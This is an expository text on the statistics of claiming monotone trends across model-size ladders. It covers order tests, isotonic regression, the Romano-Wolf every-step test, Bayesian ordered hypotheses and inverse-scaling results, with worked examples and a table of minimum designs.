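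In a registered replication on five Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, both risks fell in the same class again. For dispositions, that result depended on the smallest model, which never reached the target because it lost too much general knowledge during training. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20), estimated from only four sizes.

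## When a monotone trend can be claimed

A ladder can have ample power to detect a slope and still be much too small to show that a behaviour rises at every size. An experimenter who writes that a behaviour "increases with size" may mean any of four claims, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Slope: the average change per doubling is not zero.
- Ordering: the results fit a rising order better than they fit no difference between sizes.
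- Every step: the expected result goes the same way at each step from one size to the next.
- Continuation: the trend goes on beyond the largest size tested.

In the worked example, the models from 1 to 16 billion parameters had mean scores of 10, 14, 12, 18 and 21. The regression on these means supports the slope claim, with a p-value of about 0.03. The drop in the mean between 2 and 4 billion parameters is evidence against the every-step claim.

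### Testing for an order

The Jonckheere–Terpstra test counts how often the larger model scores higher across all pairs of results from different sizes. With one mean per size, the example has ten pairs, and the larger model scores higher in nine. If size made no difference, all 120 possible orders of the five means would be equally likely. One order has no reversed pairs and four have exactly one, so the p-value is 5/120, or 0.042, if the direction was named in advance. Allowing for either direction doubles it to 0.083. The regression gives a smaller p-value from the same means because it uses the distances between them and assumes normal scatter.

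Software usually applies the test to individual runs, which gives 90 pairs for five sizes with three seeds each. Doing so treats the runs as independent, so the result holds only for these five checkpoints.

Page's test checks for a trend when results come in matched blocks. It ranks the sizes within each block, then adds up each size's ranks across blocks. Model families work well as blocks, but seed labels usually don't. If two families have three sizes each, the probability that both match a predicted order by chance is 1 in 36, so adding a second family can support a trend claim when one ladder is too short to do so alone.

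Other ordered tests use isotonic regression, which finds the never-falling sequence closest to the observed means. In the notation of *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020), it minimises

Σ w_i(ȳ_i − μ_i)², subject to μ_1 ≤ μ_2 ≤ … ≤ μ_k,

where the weight w_i is n_i/σ_i², the inverse of the variance of that mean. (For a claim about size in general, the variance should include τ².) The calculation is simple. Wherever a mean is lower than the one before it, the analyst replaces both with their weighted average, and repeats this until nothing falls. In the example, 14 and 12 become 13 and 13, and the fit is 10, 13, 13, 18, 21. An isotonic curve can't fall, whatever the data, so a rising one in a plot is no evidence of a rising trend.

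A close isotonic fit is evidence for a monotone trend. Of the 120 ways to assign the five means to the five sizes, three give an isotonic fit at least as close as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.025.

Williams' test, which toxicologists use for rising doses of a chemical, compares the isotonic estimate for the highest dose with the mean of the untreated group. On a ladder, the smallest model would take the place of the untreated group. Such tests gain power by testing for a trend in only one direction. *Linear Mixed Effects Models under Inequality Constraints with Applications* reports simulations with four groups of 12 in which the ordinary F-test for any difference had a power of 0.58, well below that of Williams' test. Vanbrabant, Van De Schoot and Rosseel (2015), in *Constrained statistical inference*, found that specifying the complete order of five groups in advance cut the sample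 needed for a medium effect from 40 to 23 per group.

### Why a significant trend test is not enough

All these tests compare a flat line with a rising order, and a curve with a dip is neither, so a small p-value means only that the flat line fits badly. Suppose the true means of the five checkpoints were 10, 14, 12, 18 and 21. With more seeds, the Jonckheere–Terpstra p-value on the runs would approach zero, even though the true mean falls between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

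Vanbrabant and colleagues showed this by simulation. They fixed the first and last of four means and moved the middle two out of order. The power of the ordered test hardly changed, because it depends mostly on the first and last means.

Mabikwa, Greenwood and colleagues (2017) warn that trend tests don't test for monotonicity, although medical researchers have read small p-values from them as evidence of a steady increase. Their review, *Assessing the reporting of categorised quantitative variables in observational epidemiological studies*, covered 14 studies that had divided a continuous risk factor into groups, eight of which ran a trend test. A routine described in *Effects of the PPARα Agonist and Widely Used Antihyperlipidemic Drug Gemfibrozil* goes further and uses Jonckheere's trend test to decide whether to compare doses with Williams' test or with one that doesn't assume a monotone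 response. That is defensible when biology makes a steady response likely, but on a model-size ladder it would assume the monotone trend the experimenter wants to show.

Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend a preliminary check that treats the order as the null hypothesis and tests it against the alternative that the means can take any values. In the example, this gives a p-value of about 0.6 for the five checkpoints, so the data don't contradict a rising order. But with few seeds the check would rarely reject a rising order even if it were false, so passing it adds little evidence for the trend.

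### What counting allows

Some ladders have too few sizes to support a claim of monotone ordering, whatever the scores are. If size has no effect, and every size has the same number of seeds and the same variance, there is a 1/k! probability that the k size means fall in an order specified in advance.

| Sizes | Chance of a named order | Chance of a perfect order in either direction |
|---|---|---|
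| 3 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1/24 = 0.042 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 1/120 = 0.008 | 0.017 |

Three sizes can therefore never reach the 5% level by order alone. Four can if the experimenter named the direction beforehand, and five can even without that. Adding seeds doesn't change these limits, because they depend only on the number of sizes. The accuracy changes that Zeng and colleagues measured at three sizes are in perfect order, but a third of three-size ladders with no real trend would also be in perfect order, rising or falling, by chance. A regression can get below 5% with three sizes, but only by assuming normal scatter and only if the points lie almost exactly on a line.

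A similar count applies to one step between two fixed checkpoints. If the two models are equally good and each has n seeds, the chance that every run of the larger model beats every run of the smaller one is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. That is 1/6 with two seeds each, 1/20 with three, 1/70 with four and 1/252 with five. Three seeds give exactly 0.05, so a rank test needs a fourth to get below it.

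These counts ignore how far apart the scores are. In Li's DPO experiments, the three repaired runs at 1.5 billion parameters scored about 49% and the two runs at 3 billion about 14%. For that 35-point drop, the rank test gives a p-value of 1/10, the smallest possible with three runs against two, while a t-test gives about 0.0001. A drop that large is hard to doubt even with so few seeds. But when the gap is only a couple of standard deviations, the t-test's p-value depends much more on the assumption of normal scatter, which we can't check with only a few runs.

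### Every step must pass its own test

Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, worked out what it takes to claim an increase at every step. In finance, a theory may predict that average returns rise from each group of shares to the next. The null hypothesis has to include any pattern with a dip or plateau. The test computes a t value for each step. If the smallest exceeds the ordinary one-sided cutoff, every step is significant and the claim holds.

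No correction for multiple tests is necessary, because the claim requires every step to pass. In the worst case, one step is flat and all the others are very steep. The steep steps pass, and the flat one passes by chance 5% of the time.

An earlier test for the same purpose used a cutoff calculated for a completely flat trend. That cutoff is valid only if the trend must either rise throughout or never rise. Romano and Wolf show that if a plateau is possible, the rate of false claims can reach 0.05^(1/N) for N independent steps, which is 47% for four steps. Neighbouring steps on a ladder aren't independent because they share a size mean. An overestimate at 2 billion parameters, for example, makes the step before it look larger and the step after it look smaller. In simulations with two steps, this negative correlation made false claims more common.

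The 1/120 chance of five means falling in perfect order assumes that model size has no effect, so a perfect order isn't evidence at that level that every step is real. If three steps are steep and the fourth is flat, the means still come out in order half the time.

Data on 1,008 months of share returns show how much stricter the proper rule is. Romano and Wolf sorted shares into five groups by their return in the previous month, separately for small, mid-size and large firms. The average return fell at every step in all three cases. The earlier test confirmed a strict fall for small and mid-size firms, but the every-step rule confirmed it only for small ones. For mid-size firms, the weakest step had a t value of 1.33, below the required 1.67.

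In the worked example, seed noise gives each step a standard error of 1.63 points, and the one-sided cutoff with 10 degrees of freedom is 1.81.

| Step, in billions of parameters | Change | t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | +4 | 2.4 |
| 2 to 4 | −2 | −1.2 |
| 4 to 8 | +6 | 3.7 |
| 8 to 16 | +3 | 1.8 |

Three steps pass, the last of them barely. The estimate for the other step falls, and no sensible test can confirm a rise there, so the experimenter can't claim that every step rises. The 95% interval for that step runs from −5.6 to +1.6 points, which includes a small rise, so the data don't establish a dip either. Even if the true trend were the fitted line, with the estimated scatter around it, a new ladder of this design would give five means in order less than 45% of the time. The experimenter can report a positive average slope but can't call the trend monotone or non-monotone.

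Dropping the 4-billion-parameter model would remove the reversal but invalidate the test. Romano and Wolf require that the choice of groups not depend on the data.

Romano and Wolf see no clear way to set up a test for a monotone trend that may include flat steps. But an experimenter can often support a more modest claim, that no step falls by more than a tolerance named in advance. In the example, the one-sided 95% lower bound for the worst step is −5.0 points. If the experimenter had decided in advance that a fall of 6 points was harmless, they could claim that no step between these models falls by more than 6 points. This claim needs no correction for the number of steps, for the same reason as before.

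### The price of the every-step claim

If the true score rises by exactly σ at each of four steps and τ is zero, each step has a 76% chance of appearing as an increase with one seed per size, and all four do at most 33% of the time. With three seeds, all four appear as increases at most 63% of the time. Claiming a monotone trend also requires each step to be significant, and with three seeds the chance that all four are is only about 0.3%, although a test of the overall slope on the same ladder detects the trend about 94% of the time.

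Testing whether the trend holds at every step with 80% power would take about 22 seeds at each size, or six if each step were 2σ. One run at each size takes 31 units of compute in total, so 22 seeds would take 682 units.

Testing fewer sizes helps here, contrary to the usual advice for slopes. With the same trend of σ per doubling, models of 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters give only two steps, of 2σ each. Five seeds per size are then enough, for a total of 105 units. In Romano and Wolf's simulations, merging ten steps into five, each twice as large, similarly raised the power from under 5% to nearly 100%. The claim then covers only the three sizes tested, and there could be any number of dips between them.

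The analysis so far concerns fixed checkpoints. For a claim about size in general, each step also contains two size-level deviations, which can't be measured with one checkpoint per size without assuming a shape for the trend. If τ equals σ and the trend rises by σ per doubling, the true means of five checkpoints are in order at most 33% of the time, and adding seeds would only make the estimates of those means more precise. The general claim needs several families or several pretraining runs at each size. If the experimenter only counts whether each family rises or falls at a given step, five families that all rise give a p-value of 1/32, while four give 1/16, which isn't enough.

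### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the means rise with model size. The analyst starts with a prior that treats all sizes alike, so each of the k! orders is equally likely, and computes the probability of the rising order given the data. *Combine Statistical Thinking With Open Scientific Practice* (2018) describes an easy way to do this by simulation. The analyst draws many sets of means from both the prior and the posterior, and counts the share of each that follows the rising order. The posterior share divided by the prior share is the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the data are under the ordering than under the unrestricted model.

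For the five checkpoints in the example, with σ taken as 2 points and a very wide prior on the means, the posterior probability of the rising order is about 10%. Its prior probability was 1/120, so the Bayes factor is about 12. Taken alone, this factor makes the support for a monotone trend look stronger than it is, because the order in which the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models swap places has a posterior probability of about 75%. The factor is high only because most of the other 119 orders are much less probable, including those in which the largest model ranks last.

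Mulder (2026), in *Prior Probabilities for Constrained Hypotheses*, explains why one should report both the Bayes factor and the posterior probability. The Bayes factor measures the evidence for an ordering, whereas the posterior probability also depends on how plausible the ordering was beforehand. The Bayes factor can't exceed 1 divided by the ordering's prior probability, so its maximum is 6 for three sizes, 24 for four and 120 for five.

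The choice of prior probability can change the conclusion. Software often gives every hypothesis on the analyst's list the same prior probability. If the list has two entries, "rising at every step" and "anything else", the rising order starts at 1/2 instead of 1/120, and the same data raise it to about 93%. Mulder recounts an older example with four groups, in which the probability of one ordering fell from 0.80 to 0.31 when the analyst added more orderings to the list. Mulder recommends deriving each hypothesis's prior probability from a single prior on the parameters. For a ladder of k sizes, this gives the rising order a prior probability of 1/k!, unless the analyst also reserves some probability for exact ties between sizes.

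Researchers with good reasons to expect a monotone trend can give it a prior probability above 1/k!, but they should say so and show how the conclusion changes under the more neutral 1/k! prior.

### A smooth curve from one seed

Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, tested whether their trend held with new seeds. Given an image, their system picks the one true statement out of three. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four amounts of data. This varies training-set size rather than model size, but the statistical problem is the same. The table gives the error rate on 1,000 test items, in percent.

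| Training examples | Seed 42 | Seed 13 | Seed 73 | Seed 101 | Mean of the three new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.97 |
| 2,348 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 4.03 |
| 2,600 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 4.07 |
| 3,000 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.07 |

With seed 42, the only seed used for the competition, the error fell steadily up to 2,600 examples. The run with 3,000 examples had been interrupted and resumed, so it wasn't a clean comparison. With the three new seeds, the error stayed flat as the number of examples grew. Most of the original trend came from one unusually poor run at 2,000 examples.

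A significance test on the original runs would not have caught this. Resampling the test items gave a 95% interval of −2.0 to −0.1 points for the first step, from 4.9 to 3.9%. That interval excludes zero, but it leaves out the variation between seeds. A better reason for caution is that three results with no underlying trend would fall in a given order one time in six.

The results from the new seeds don't rule out a small effect from more data. Pooling the spread across the four sizes gives a 95% interval of about −0.5 to +0.7 points for the change from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. That excludes the 1.4-point improvement seen with seed 42, but not an improvement of up to about 0.7 points. Hoque and Hossain write that three seeds per size "exclude only large effects".

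### Trends that really do reverse

Some reversals are real effects rather than noise. The clearest case is the counting task of Zhao and colleagues, who trained 250 seeds at every size. They trained small models to count upwards on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. Mean accuracy fell and then rose as they widened four-layer models, but only rose as they added layers at a fixed width. Both changes add parameters, so the shape of the trend depended on whether the models grew in width or depth.

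The successful runs, those that got at least half the sequences right, kept improving, so the dip came from a fall in the proportion of runs that succeeded. Anyone claiming a monotone trend therefore has to say which quantity is monotone. Someone who can do only one training run should care about the mean over all runs, while someone who trains ten and keeps the best can look at the successful ones. Reporting only the successful runs without saying so would hide the dip.

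Interest in such reversals in large language models began with the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, whose results appeared in 2023. Later tests on even larger models showed that most of the winning tasks were U-shaped, with performance falling and then recovering as model size increases. Choosing better metrics removes some of this irregularity but not all of it, according to the literature that Lourie and colleagues review in *Small-Scale Experiments*.

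The most systematic recent evidence comes from *On the Limits of Scale*, in which Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models from four families on 29,386 questions about images, sorted into subtasks such as solving jigsaws or organic chemistry. For every pair of models in a family, they counted the questions that only the smaller model got right and those that only the larger one got right. They recorded inverse scaling when the smaller model's count was higher by at least five, which happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons.

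These reversals are mostly local. Of the 171 combinations of family and subtask with at least one reversal, 87% have accuracy curves that go up and down instead of falling steadily. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest models in each family, the smaller one led by five or more questions in 9 of 666 comparisons. Accuracy usually rises with model size overall but drops at some steps, so the claim of a positive slope tends to hold where the claim of improvement at every step fails.

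It is harder to determine how many of the 375 reversals are real. Only 133 have a p-value below 0.05 before any correction. If every pair of models had been equally good, one-sided tests on 10,434 comparisons could have produced up to about 520 such results by chance, so the count alone is not evidence that any of the reversals are real. Saxena and colleagues rightly call these p-values exploratory. The largest reversals are harder to attribute to chance. On detecting forged images, an InternVL model with 2 billion parameters beat one with 30 billion on 30 questions and lost on none. Thirteen subtasks also show reversals in at least three of the four families, which is better evidence that something about the task causes them.

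It is still unclear whether size is the cause. Each size has one published checkpoint, and models in a family may differ in their training data or image encoder. The InternVL model with 30 billion parameters uses only 3 billion at a time, and excluding models of this kind leaves 193 cases. The prompt also affects the results. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, only 96 of the 375 reversals stayed above the threshold, and 101 changed direction.

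Their report also cites published scores for three Qwen3-VL models on a counting benchmark, which fall from 88.4% to 84.9% to 80.5% as size rises from 2 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. Three scores would consistently rise or fall with size one time in three by chance, so this is only weak evidence of inverse scaling.

Other results look stronger than they are because of how their problems were selected. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems with inverse scaling, on which small models average 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. When problems are chosen because small models do better on them, the selection itself creates part of the gap. Testing newly trained models on the same problems would show how much of the gap remains.

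### Beyond the largest size

Performance on the U-shaped tasks recovered at model sizes larger than those in the contest, and no test on the contest's sizes could have ruled that out. A monotone trend across the tested sizes therefore does not establish that the trend continues at larger ones.

Even when the trend is a straight line, a short ladder predicts poorly. In the worked example, the line gives a score of 22.8 at 32 billion parameters, with a 95% prediction interval of ± 9.4, or about 13 to 32, for the mean of three new runs. The 16-billion model already scored 21, so the experimenter can't say with confidence that the 32-billion model will do better.

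The assumption of a linear trend is itself doubtful. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. Prediction seems to work better when the pretraining data are the same at every model size, which experimenters can't always verify for published models.

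The best available evidence that a trend continues at larger sizes is a successful prediction. The experimenter fits the trend to the smaller sizes and publishes a prediction interval for a larger model before training it. If the result falls inside the interval, the supported range extends to that size and no further. The interval also has to be narrow enough that the result could plausibly fall outside it, whereas almost any result would have fallen between 13 and 32.

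### Minimum designs and wording

The designs below are the smallest that can support each claim at the 5% level, but most need more runs to have a good chance of doing so.

| Claim | Minimum design | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, for size in general | Three sizes in principle; in practice five, which with one seed each detect about 1.9σ per doubling if τ = σ | "Between 1 and 16 billion parameters, the score rose on average by b points per doubling" |
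| Ordering, for size in general | Four sizes if the direction was named in advance, otherwise five | "The results fit a rising order better than no difference" |
| Every step, for these checkpoints | Four seeds at every size for a rank test; about 22 for 80% power if each of four steps is σ | "Each of these models scored higher than the next smaller one after this training" |
| Every step, for size in general | Five families or sets of checkpoints covering every size, if only directions count | "The expected score rises at each step between the sizes tested" |
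| Continuation | A published prediction from the smaller sizes, then a run at a larger one | "The trend held up to 32 billion parameters"; for larger models, "we forecast", with an interval |
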